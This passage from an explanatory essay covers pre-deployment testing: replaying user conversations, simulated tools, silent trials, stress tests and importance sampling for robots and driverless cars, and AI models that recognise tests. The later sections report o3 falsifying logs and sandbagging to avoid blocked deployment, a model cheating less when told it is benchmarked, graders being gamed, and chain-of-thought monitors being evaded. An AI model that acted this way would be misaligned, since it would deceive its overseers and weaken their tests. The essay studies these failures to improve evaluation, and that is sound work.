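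The environment changed more. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the software that serves real users, which they have since fixed. Tools were the other cause, because a web search gives different results a month later and a file that the old model opened may no longer exist. Misbehaviour that involves a tool, such as calculator hacking, depends on how the tool responds.

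Reweighting the conversations could correct the error from the messages but not the error from the environment, because a difference in how the replay works affects every conversation. Developers can check for environment errors before a release by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the result with its known record, since any difference comes from the replay.

The age of the messages also matters a little. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones might have been better.

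### Simulated tools for agents

Tools are a bigger problem for agents, which may call them hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs and send requests. A developer can't easily restore every file and website to its earlier state. It also shouldn't run an untested model on live systems, since the model might do the damage the test was meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to agents running GPT-5.4, and replayed them with GPT-5.5 before its release. When the agent called a tool, the simulating model wrote the response. It could consult

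- the original run, so that an identical call got an identical answer, including any errors;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of earlier tool calls and their responses; and
- network services that it could read but not change.

To test how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed a third model a real and a simulated version of the end of a task and asked which was real. When the simulation used none of these aids, the model chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time. When it used all of them, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the model could not tell the versions apart.

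That is a large improvement, but the judge was GPT-5.4, the same model that wrote the simulated responses, so it may miss flaws in them. The researchers also spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other. A difference too subtle for the judge to detect might still affect how an agent behaves, as slight changes in lighting affected Jain and colleagues' robot arms. The researchers got more direct evidence by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks with the simulated tools. The rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, and OpenAI describes them as "just about" within the margin of error. The test covered only tasks whose complete code the researchers could recover, and the users were the company's own staff.

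### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to share these conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models.

The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The typical error of 1.5 is a median, which a few large misses affect less. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time. This is better than guessing, but someone who used them to choose the safer model would be wrong more than a third of the time. WildChat is more useful for estimating whether a problem is common or rare, since most estimates were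 within a factor of three.

Outsiders also can't read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it replies, because OpenAI doesn't publish it. OpenAI's graders use it to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error for dishonest behaviour on WildChat rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be chance. WildChat consists of chats with earlier OpenAI models, so it may predict the behaviour of other companies' models less well. It also contains nothing like the long tasks that agents now perform.

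Real messages are also harder for a model to recognise as a test than invented ones, public or private. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Another copy of GPT-5.2, asked to classify the model's conversations, labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests. The conventional tests were recognisable by their format, such as exam questions. But GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations in this comparison. A newer model continuing an older model's conversation might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

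### Rare failures, single replies and changing users

OpenAI says its experiments can detect failures only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. The automatic search for new kinds of misbehaviour is less sensitive than this. Williams and colleagues assume that it detects anything that occurs at least 10 times in a sample of about 700,000, so they can rule out new kinds only down to about 1 in 35,000. At a million messages a day, a failure just below that rate would happen nearly 30 times a day. Developers therefore still need tests designed to find rare failures.

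The replay also stops after one reply. In early experiments, continuing the conversation did not noticeably improve the forecasts. That may be because the researchers' 20 categories mostly concern things a model can do in a single reply. A single-reply replay would not have shown OpenAI's long-running model forgetting its instructions over many hours, unless the sample contained such a run.

Users can change what they ask once they know what a new model can do. If GPT-5.4 had been the first model able to book flights, no conversation with GPT-5.2 would have contained a serious attempt to book one, so replaying more of those conversations would not have shown how GPT-5.4 handles bookings. The four releases in the study were similar products, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about a sudden jump in what a model can do.

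The same grader marks the forecast and the outcome, so comparing them can't reveal an error it makes in both. If it misses half of all lies in each, the forecast will still look perfect. The researchers had validated their graders earlier, but they agree that a model could evade the graders if it learned to hide its intentions when writing out its reasoning.

OpenAI studied its own product with its own models as graders, on data that nobody else can inspect. It registered its forecasts publicly, which limits how much it could adjust them afterwards, and it reported the failed hypothesis, the 21-fold miss and two mistakes in its figures that had both favoured the method. Another company would have to repeat the study before anyone could say how well the method works elsewhere.

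### Running the new system silently beside the old one

Developers can also run the new system on live inputs while the old one stays in use, recording what the new system would have done without acting on it. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends such a silent trial between testing a medical model on old records and using it at the bedside. The inputs are current and have the same kinds of delays, gaps and formatting errors that they will have after release.

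Running a model silently also prevents its alerts from affecting the outcome it is tested against. In the four-site study of Epic's second sepsis model, the new version triggered the alerts and the old one ran silently. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a culture, and those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so an alert could help cause a patient to be counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. Running both versions silently would have removed it, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

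For a model that only predicts, a silent trial can come very close to deployment. It still leaves out how people respond, such as whether nurses start to ignore the alerts when most of them are false. A silent trial of a chatbot amounts to replaying conversations that are seconds old instead of weeks old. The user sees and answers only the old model's reply, so the new model is again tested one reply at a time.

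With the delivery robot, the old software would steer while the new software received the same camera images and recorded its own commands. The makers could check every moment when the two disagreed. But if the new software would have turned left where the old one went straight, all the later images would come from a street the robot would not have been on, and the makers couldn't tell from the recording how the new software's trip would have ended.

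## Stress tests under abnormal conditions

Random trips and replayed records seldom include rare hazards, such as a loose dog approaching the delivery robot, so testers have to stage them. In a stress test, testers make conditions harsher or stranger than in normal use. They may want to find a failure, measure how much stress the system can take before it fails, or estimate how often a rare failure happens. The same result supports different conclusions depending on the goal.

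The makers could look for failures by sending a remote-controlled dog at the robot from every direction until the robot does something dangerous. If the robot swerves into the road, it could do the same in the city, as long as real dogs can behave like the remote-controlled one. If it never does anything dangerous, that is reassuring only if the search was thorough.

Testers could measure the margin by loading the robot with heavier and heavier parcels until it fails to stop on a slope. If it stops with 30 kg and fails with 35 kg, its limit is at least 10 kg above the heaviest permitted parcel, which weighs 20 kg. The failure at 35 kg is not a reason to keep the robot off the streets if nobody will load it with that much.

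Margins can also distinguish between passes that a pass-or-fail score would treat alike. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, a free program for driverless cars, in simulation. In 150 runs it never hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk. In 140 runs the car waited several seconds after the pedestrian had cleared its path, but in six it drove through less than a second later.

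To estimate a failure rate, the robot's makers would stage the encounter with the dog many times, measure how often the robot fails, and correct for how rare dogs are in deployment. Each failure raises the estimate, and a run without failures lowers the upper bound on the rate of failures involving dogs. Neither result is evidence about hazards the makers did not stage.

### Breaking parts on purpose

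In fault injection, engineers break or distort one part of a system and watch what the rest does. The robot's makers could cut its radio link halfway through a trip. Some operators of online services inject faults while customers are using the service. Netflix, for example, built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down the company's servers at random. The fault is then the only artificial part of the test, because the requests and the load come from real customers.

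If engineers shut down a server in a live service and customers notice nothing, the service can survive losing that server under that day's load. It might still fail if two servers went down together, and a service with 100 servers has 4,950 possible pairs to test. Real customers suffer if the service fails the test, so engineers usually start with a small part of the service and keep a way to stop the experiment.

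Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, injected faults into a commercial program for driverless trucks in a simulator. While another vehicle cut in front of the truck, they added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position, which nobody would do in real traffic. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never collided. A simple textbook model of a driver collided in 40% of its runs.

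The researchers then let two search programs choose the errors. One caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs and the other in about 3%. These figures measure how good the searches were at causing collisions, so they don't contradict the random runs. By the 3/n rule, the random runs still put a ceiling of about 1 in 670 on the collision rate under random errors of this kind. The searches show that collisions are possible even when the rate is below this ceiling, and they provide examples.

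### Searching for the likeliest failure

A search that accepts any failure will usually find one, but it may be useless. An oncoming car can always swerve into the robot's path at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the likeliest route to a failure. Their method works as follows:

1. Engineers build a simulator in which chance events, such as gusts of wind or other drivers' moves, have known probabilities.
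2. A learning program chooses these events at each step of a run.
3. The program receives the logarithm of each event's probability as its score, so unlikely events cost it more. If the run ends without a failure, it also pays a penalty that grows with the distance by which the system avoided one.
4. It repeats the run many times and adjusts its choices to raise its total.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the best total is the most likely one the program has found. Suppose the robot hits someone either after a single event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 or after three independent events with a probability of 1 in 20 each. The three events together have a probability of 1 in 8,000, so the single event scores better.

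Lee and colleagues tried the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near-collision in 18 of them. Several happened because the simulated pilots took five seconds to obey a first instruction. The aircraft could cross in altitude during that time, so that the one told to climb was now the lower of the two. In other cases, a pilot first did the opposite of what the system advised, which pilots rarely do.

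The 18% does not estimate how often near-collisions would happen in normal use. In ordinary simulations of almost 6 million encounters, another version of ACAS X had a near-collision in about 1 in 5,700. Lee and colleagues also could not tell whether the search had missed a near-collision in the other 82 encounters or none was reachable. A search can miss failures that another method would find. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) used a new search method to find failures of a simulated car near a pedestrian in scenarios where other learning methods had found none.

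The number of failures a search finds is also a poor measure of its value. In the truck experiment, adaptive stress testing succeeded 94.6% of the time, but it tended to repeat one pattern and used very improbable errors. The other search found only nine collisions, but they were more varied and involved errors about as likely as those in the random runs. An engineer deciding what to fix first would probably learn more from those nine collisions.

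### Making rare events common

Importance sampling gives a failure rate, which neither search does. It makes a hazard common in the test, then corrects the result for how much more often the hazard occurred there than it would in deployment. This correction uses the same density ratio as the correction for wet and dry trips.

Suppose the robot meets a loose dog once in 10,000 trips, and its makers stage one on half of 2,000 test trips. The weight of each failure with a dog is the hazard's true frequency divided by its test frequency:

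(1/10,000) / (1/2) = 0.0002.

If the robot fails on 50 of the 1,000 trips with a dog, the estimated rate of such failures is 50 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or 5 in a million trips. The makers would need about 10 million ordinary trips to see 50 of these failures. The raw failure rate in the test, 2.5%, is 5,000 times too high.

Staging trips with a dog leaves the failure rate without one uncertain. Each of the 1,000 trips without a dog has a weight of about 2, so a single failure among them would add 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, 200 times as much as all 50 failures with a dog. Even if none of these trips fails, the ceiling on the failure rate without a dog is still 3/1,000. The makers have measured one contribution to the failure rate precisely, but they know only as much about the rest as they can learn from 1,000 ordinary trips. Their estimate also depends on how often they assumed the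 robot meets a dog. If it meets one every 1,000 trips, the estimate is ten times too low.

Importance sampling has the largest advantage over ordinary random sampling when failures occur in only a small part of the possible conditions. In the cruise control example in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), the failures lie at the edge of the tested range, where ordinary random sampling would probably catch too few of them.

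Traffic is hard to stress-test because a crash may require several cars to make particular moves in a particular order. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated cars to decide when to make a dangerous move near the driverless car under test. On a two-lane highway, the car crashed in about 1 in 310 tests of 400 metres each, compared with 1 in 6.3 million in natural traffic. To estimate the crash rate in natural traffic, they counted each crash, on average, as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash. The estimate agreed with the result of 234 million tests in simulated natural traffic. Their method needed about 91,000 tests to reach the precision that natural traffic reached in 190 million, or 2,100 times fewer.

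The method requires overlap, so every sequence of moves that could cause a crash in real traffic must have some chance of appearing in the test. Even with overlap, the estimate can be wrong. Feng and colleagues rejected a version of the training that produced more and more crashes as it went on but underestimated the true crash rate. This can happen when a test keeps producing one kind of crash. The kinds it rarely produces have large weights in the estimate, and a test of limited length may contain none of them.

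Several of the same researchers have since built a fuller test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Liu and colleagues used it to test Autoware over about 3,500 simulated laps of a test town and estimated one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

To check the simulator, the researchers compared the crash rate of its human drivers with crash records from Michigan. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles and the real ones 3.00 times. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had adjusted how often the simulated drivers made mistakes until the crashes matched real statistics. They also gave Autoware the true positions of other vehicles instead of making it detect them, so their estimate leaves out every crash that faulty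 perception would cause. Either problem could change the estimate, but the error would have to be enormous to bring Autoware's crash rate down to the human rate.

### From harsher conditions to milder ones

People often argue that a system that passes under harsh conditions will also pass under mild ones. This is true when strain rises steadily with load, as on a bridge. By the same reasoning, the robot's makers could infer from a test with a 30 kg parcel that the robot can also stop when carrying 20 kg.

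Warner and colleagues drew the truck's position errors from the worst distribution a sensor could have and still meet its specification, and they expect a better sensor to be at least as safe. This is reasonable if only the size of the errors matters. But a smaller error that always points the same way could be less safe, because it doesn't partly cancel out as errors that vary randomly over time do.

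Ordinary software contains documented exceptions. Suppose the robot has one processor that never interrupts a task once it has started. Analysing a complicated camera image takes 5 milliseconds. An urgent braking check arrives after 4.5 milliseconds, takes 2 milliseconds to run, and must finish by the 8-millisecond mark. A 10-millisecond map update is also waiting. When the image is done, the processor runs the braking check first and finishes it at 7 milliseconds, before its deadline.

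With a simpler image, the analysis takes only 4 milliseconds. The braking check has not arrived by then, so the processor starts the map update, which keeps it busy until 14 milliseconds. The braking check finishes at 16 milliseconds, twice its deadline, so the robot fails with the simpler image even though it passes with the harder one.

A timing anomaly occurs when an improvement in one task's timing makes other tasks late. *Dependency Graph Approach for Multiprocessor Real-Time Synchronization* (2018) credits Graham with observing this on machines with several processors, where finishing one task early can delay the whole schedule. *Eliminating Timing Anomalies in Scheduling Periodic Segmented Self-Suspending Tasks with Release Jitter* (2024) describes a task that misses its deadline because another task's start time became less variable. A test that runs every task at its slowest may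 therefore miss the worst case, and *A Timing-Anomaly Free Dynamic Scheduling on Heterogeneous Systems* (2026) warns that conventional worst-case analysis can be unsafe. Designers can remove the anomaly by restricting the order in which tasks run, but this makes scheduling less flexible.

Learned models often have no such order of difficulty, or have a different one from what their testers expect. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each easy question with a harder one that needs all the same steps and more. For example, one easy question is how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the harder one is how many windows there are if each bedroom has two.

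Solving a harder question was only modest evidence that a model would solve the easier one paired with it. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a 92.2% chance of getting the easier question right when it had solved the harder one. Part of the shortfall is random, since the model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. The small gain over its overall success rate on easy questions is more telling. In programming, it solved 85.5% of the easy questions overall and 88.1% of those whose harder partner it had solved. In instruction following, the gain was larger, from 84.2% to 91.8%. More capable models were usually more consistent, so current models would probably do better than these older ones.

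The same problem arises in tests of driverless cars. When a car passes a staged case, Liu and colleagues assume that it would very probably pass similar cases too, and they skip cases so easy that the car has to do little or nothing. But they also cite a finding that over 90% of driverless car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Unusual conditions could still be more dangerous per mile, because this figure is a share of crashes rather than a rate. If 99% of miles are ordinary, for example, the unusual ones would be about 11 times as dangerous. Even so, a programme that tested only unusual conditions would miss the circumstances of most crashes.

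The second test, in full traffic, does include ordinary situations. In one, Autoware stopped at a green light and blocked the junction because its prediction software ignored traffic lights and so predicted that a car facing a red light would drive on.

### Auditor agents

Testers can't stress a language agent by increasing a single quantity, such as weight, so some developers use other AI agents to look for conditions that cause trouble. In December 2026, OpenAI described its auditor agents, which have a large computing budget. An auditor alters a task or its surroundings, observes what the model does, and adapts its next attempt. OpenAI uses auditors to look for failures that are too rare to appear in ordinary traffic, that need conditions its existing tests don't cover, or that would do too much harm in deployment. The auditors have elicited several kinds of misbehaviour, including using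 other people's credentials and making up missing records.

OpenAI gives no rates for these failures, and they can't be calculated from the audits. An auditor that succeeds once in 500 attempts has built each attempt on the ones before, so its success rate depends on the auditor as much as on the model. Importance sampling can't correct for this, because nobody knows how often the tasks an auditor invents would occur in real use. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into fixed tests for comparing models, but these tests have the same weakness as its selected hard prompts, which predicted real rates poorly.

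A clean audit is hard to interpret unless someone has measured what auditors miss. In 2025, Anthropic used an earlier agent to produce thousands of simulated interactions in unusual settings, and its staff assessed the results qualitatively. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes a way to measure such agents by running them many times on models with planted problems. One agent found seven of ten planted quirks, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*. With only ten quirks, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

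Suppose an auditor detects 70% of problems and raises no false alarms, and developers think there is a 20% chance that their model has a certain problem. After a clean audit, the chance is

0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = 7%.

The audit has cut the risk by almost two thirds, or by less if natural problems are harder to find than planted ones.

### The dispute over contrived scenarios

Critics object that a determined tester can build a situation in which almost any system fails, so a contrived failure proves little. The truck experiment partly supports this objection. Warner and colleagues judged four of the nine collisions from the second search unavoidable, because the truck could not have braked hard enough. Those four are not evidence of a fault in its planning software.

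Defenders reply that a contrived failure can reveal a mechanism that also operates in less contrived conditions. The near-collisions during the pilots' five-second delay required unlucky timing but no strange behaviour. Testers can check whether a failure depends on the details of a scenario by changing them. When Warner and colleagues made the cut-in distance 5 metres longer or shorter, the error patterns that adaptive stress testing had learned still caused a collision in all 200 runs, so the failure did not depend on the exact distance. With an AI agent, testers could remove the contrived elements one at a time. If removing one stops the misbehaviour, they would still need to know how often users will supply that element.

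Contrived failures can also be used to test safeguards. OpenAI uses the misbehaviour its auditors elicit to check whether its safeguards would detect and contain it. How the model came to misbehave matters less here, since a monitor should notice an agent using someone else's credentials whatever the cause. The monitor may catch a different share of misbehaviour in deployment, where it could be less obvious. The objection is therefore strong against using a contrived failure rate as a forecast, but much weaker against using the failure to repair the system.

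### Anomalies on nobody's list

All these methods build their tests from a preset list of faults or events. Engineers who inject faults decide which parts to break, and adaptive stress testing can use only the chance events in its simulator. In Feng and colleagues' highway tests, a simulated car could change lanes or choose one of 31 accelerations. No combination of these moves will produce fog or a mattress on the road, however long the search runs.

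Combinations of listed events can still surprise the people who wrote the list. In one simulated lap, a car edged slightly into Autoware's path as it entered a roundabout. Autoware planned a new path around the car but then stayed stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in one particular relative position, so a standard set of roundabout tests would probably have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

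Testers can add to the list after every accident and near miss, but they have no way to look up what is still missing. Only ordinary use includes the unlisted hazards, at their natural, low frequency. The ceiling that the robot's 3,000 clean trips put on its failure rate therefore covers failures from causes nobody has thought of. Staging the dog a million times would not lower that part of the ceiling.

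## Systems that can tell a test from deployment

Staged hazards and random trips are informative only if the system doesn't behave differently because it is in a test. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's diesel cars did behave differently. American regulators certify cars in a laboratory, where a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds while the wheels turn on rollers. Volkswagen's software recognised this procedure, partly from the position of the steering wheel. It ran the emissions controls in full during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

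In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in two Volkswagens and a third diesel car and drove them on ordinary roads. Both Volkswagens met the limit for nitrogen oxides in a laboratory, but *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder et al., 2014) reports that on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car mostly stayed within the limit, so the instruments were probably not at fault.

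Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. The California Air Resources Board then tested updated cars and found that they still emitted too much on the road. Its engineers also ran one part of the laboratory pattern repeatedly, and emissions kept rising, so they could reproduce the problem indoors by departing from the standard test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that emissions had reached up to 40 times the standard and that about 482,000 cars had the test-detecting software.

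### Why more passes of the same kind add little

If regulators had run the standard test 1,000 times on each car, the cars would have kept passing. The extra passes would have been good evidence about the software's laboratory mode but no evidence about its road mode.

A system can behave differently in a test than in deployment without having any concept of a test. Suppose an engineer walked behind the delivery robot with a stop button on all 3,000 test trips, and the robot's software had learned to slow down whenever a person is close. The robot would then have moved more slowly in the test than it will in the city. The makers could check for this by having the engineer watch from a distance on some trips.

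Even imperfect recognition can ruin a test. Suppose the robot behaves differently when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of its test trips. Only 30 of the 3,000 clean trips then show its ordinary behaviour, so the ceiling on its ordinary failure rate is 3/30, or 1 in 10. Bringing that ceiling back down to 1 in 1,000 would take 300,000 test trips. If the robot recognises every test trip, none of them shows its ordinary behaviour, and no number of trips is enough.

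The makers could correct for wet and dry streets because their log recorded the weather. To make a similar correction here, they would first have to find out which trips the system classified as tests, which the log doesn't record because the classification happens inside the system.

### How often language models recognise tests

A language model can learn to recognise tests from its training, without being programmed to do so. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early measurement of this ability by Needham and colleagues (2025), who worked with the research programme MATS and with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from tests and half from real use, also split evenly between chats and agents' work with tools. Nine models and two human reviewers judged which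 transcripts were tests.

As with the sepsis model, guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score was 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall. On agents' work, it scored 0.95 and humans scored 0.996. Chats were harder, and the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77 on them, compared with 0.81 for humans. The near-perfect human score on agents' work suggests that the agent tests of the time were easy to recognise and that models needed no unusual insight to do so.

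These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked, but not how often it suspects one unprompted. In some cases, the question made a model suspect a test. All the models also classified real use as a test too often. A model that makes this mistake will show some of its test behaviour in deployment, which makes the test slightly more informative.

The transcripts came from a fixed collection, so a model might be reading another model's work. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) instead collects new test transcripts from each model it examines, and includes tests from recent system cards, the reports developers publish about new models. A judge model reads each transcript and answers questions about whether it comes from a test.

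Another method is to read the model's chain of thought and count how often it mentions being in a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, did this for OpenAI's o3 at different points in a training stage that rewarded it for solving problems. This stage included no alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Over the stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

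They also studied a broader habit they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor a task when the task doesn't mention grading or monitoring. Metagaming increased too, even in settings where the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same. It was much rarer in real use, where reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic.

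Counting such remarks misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. In one test of whether o3 would falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of that training stage to 2.7% in the released model. Falsification and other misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had stopped writing out its reasoning about the grader.

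Developers therefore also look inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an investigator examine transcripts of automated audits, using tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice it made. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

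OpenAI's system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. It was also better at evading monitors of its chain of thought in some tests, which makes counts of its written remarks about being tested less trustworthy. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

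None of these figures alone shows how wrong a test result is. Awareness of being tested doesn't distort the result if the model behaves the same way regardless, as Anthropic asks Claude to do in its published principles. cheema's main complaint is that the Mythos 5.2 system card contains almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour.

### Suppressing the model's representation of a test

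Researchers can measure the effect of a model's test awareness by changing that awareness while keeping the test the same. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, summarises such an experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular subjects) that related to fake or suspicious content and had grown stronger during training. They then suppressed these features while testing the model.

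The share of cases in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the features. Misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The original 0% therefore depended partly on features connected with recognising the test, and probably made the model look better behaved than it would be without them.

Developers design these tests to provoke misbehaviour, so the 9% is not a forecast for deployment. Suppressing a feature might also make misbehaviour more likely for a reason unrelated to tests, for example if the feature helps the model detect suspicious requests. Researchers can check for general damage by suppressing unrelated features to the same degree and seeing whether misbehaviour also rises.

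Longterm Wiki also reports that training o3 against scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers don't share) reduced scheming but raised evaluation awareness from 2.3% to 4.5%. The rise is small, but it leaves some doubt about how much of the improvement would carry over to situations the model takes to be real.

### Six models in a test and in real use

A more direct check is to compare a model's behaviour in a test with its behaviour in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this for six models at OpenAI. They studied agents that encounter a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task and must decide how to respond. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the main figures. The test was called "Respecting warnings", and the real cases came from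 anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

All six models had lower success rates in the test than in comparable real cases, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. If they had been behaving well to look good to the testers, they would have done better in the test.

The models did notice the tests. Depending on the model, they wrote that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. (The second range is far above the 0.01% that Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed in Codex traffic, but the studies used different measures, and Hsu and Arnesen selected situations with something like a warning in them.)

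The models' success rate varied widely with what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 46.1% of attempts overall, and in 61.3% of those where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings. The rate was only 22.8% when they inferred the opposite, that it was about resisting prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. A warning in a file is also text telling the agent to do something, so an agent that expects an attack may think it should ignore the warning.

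These percentages alone don't prove that the inferred objective caused the behaviour, because a model already inclined to obey a warning might be more likely to conclude that the test is about obeying warnings. Hsu and Arnesen therefore tested this by varying what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective changed the success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one changed it in the opposite direction.

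The plain statement's lack of effect is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the models already noticed the test in well over half of cases, and the statement may have added little. The effect of naming an objective is harder to attribute to something else, because the tasks and the models stayed the same.

Test scores are hard to compare when models differ in how well they infer a test's objective. Suppose two models behave identically in real use, and in the test both succeed 61.3% of the time when they infer the right objective and 22.8% when they infer the opposite. If one infers correctly in 80% of attempts and the other in 40%, they score about 54% and 38%. A developer might conclude that the first model behaves better when it is only better at guessing the purpose of the test.

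Reweighting by how often each model mentions a test wouldn't fix this. It would treat all recognised tests alike, although the models' behaviour varied with the objective they had in mind. It would also miss tests that a model recognised but didn't mention.

### What the comparison can support

Hsu and Arnesen could match test cases to real ones only approximately. If the real warnings were clearer, or came up in easier tasks, the models would have done better in real use even if they had never recognized a test. Checking this would require running the same case both as a test and in real use, which nobody can do exactly because restaging a real case turns it into a test.

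The study also covers only one evaluation and six models from one company, which is too little to establish a general pattern. OpenAI supplied the models, the test and the private records of real use, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. However, a company that wanted to make its models look safe would have had little reason to invent a test they did badly on.

Even so, models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. This could happen if a general tendency to heed warnings affects both results and guesses about the objective add some error. The test can then help rank models even when its percentages are wrong, as with the photographs in ImageNet.

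However, the error varied so much between models that the test could rank two with similar scores in the wrong order. If one model scores 50% with a gap of 10.2 points and another scores 45% with a gap of 37.4, their success rates in real use are about 60% and 82%. OpenAI also could not correct a new model's score by adding a typical gap, because adding 24 points, roughly the middle of the range, would have been wrong by almost 14 points for the models at either end.

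### Why a test can look better or worse than real use

Volkswagen's software made the cars look cleaner than they were, and Sonnet 4.5 probably looked better behaved than it was. OpenAI's six models looked worse than they were. Whether a system looks better or worse in a test depends on what it treats as success there, and on whether that matches what the testers want to measure.

A small experiment on another model found a large effect in the more familiar direction, with the model behaving better when told it was being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose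 cheating rate went from 57% to 53%.

This does not necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that a plain statement made no difference, because peralice's sentence also hinted at the objective. A benchmark that measures behaviour is presumably checking whether the agent behaves well. The models and tasks also differed. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used one task for this comparison and calls the results very tentative.

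On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, a third the rate of the next best model, Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 exploited accidental flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, a developer who relied on the benchmark would have overestimated the improvement.

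In tests of dangerous abilities, a system can also mislead by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming so that it looks less capable and therefore safer. In one test that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, o3 found out that a high score would block its deployment. The share of samples with misaligned actions, such as giving wrong answers on purpose, rose from 1.7% at the end of the training stage to 10.8% in the released model.

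Sandbagging is hard to identify from scores alone. One group of outside testers found large improvements in GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge of biology, while another found some gains and some losses. thezvi thinks the best explanation is that the model recognised some of the tests and held back, but the groups may have measured different skills. Telling these explanations apart would take an experiment that changed the model's incentive to do well while keeping the questions the same.

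### The power to do harm

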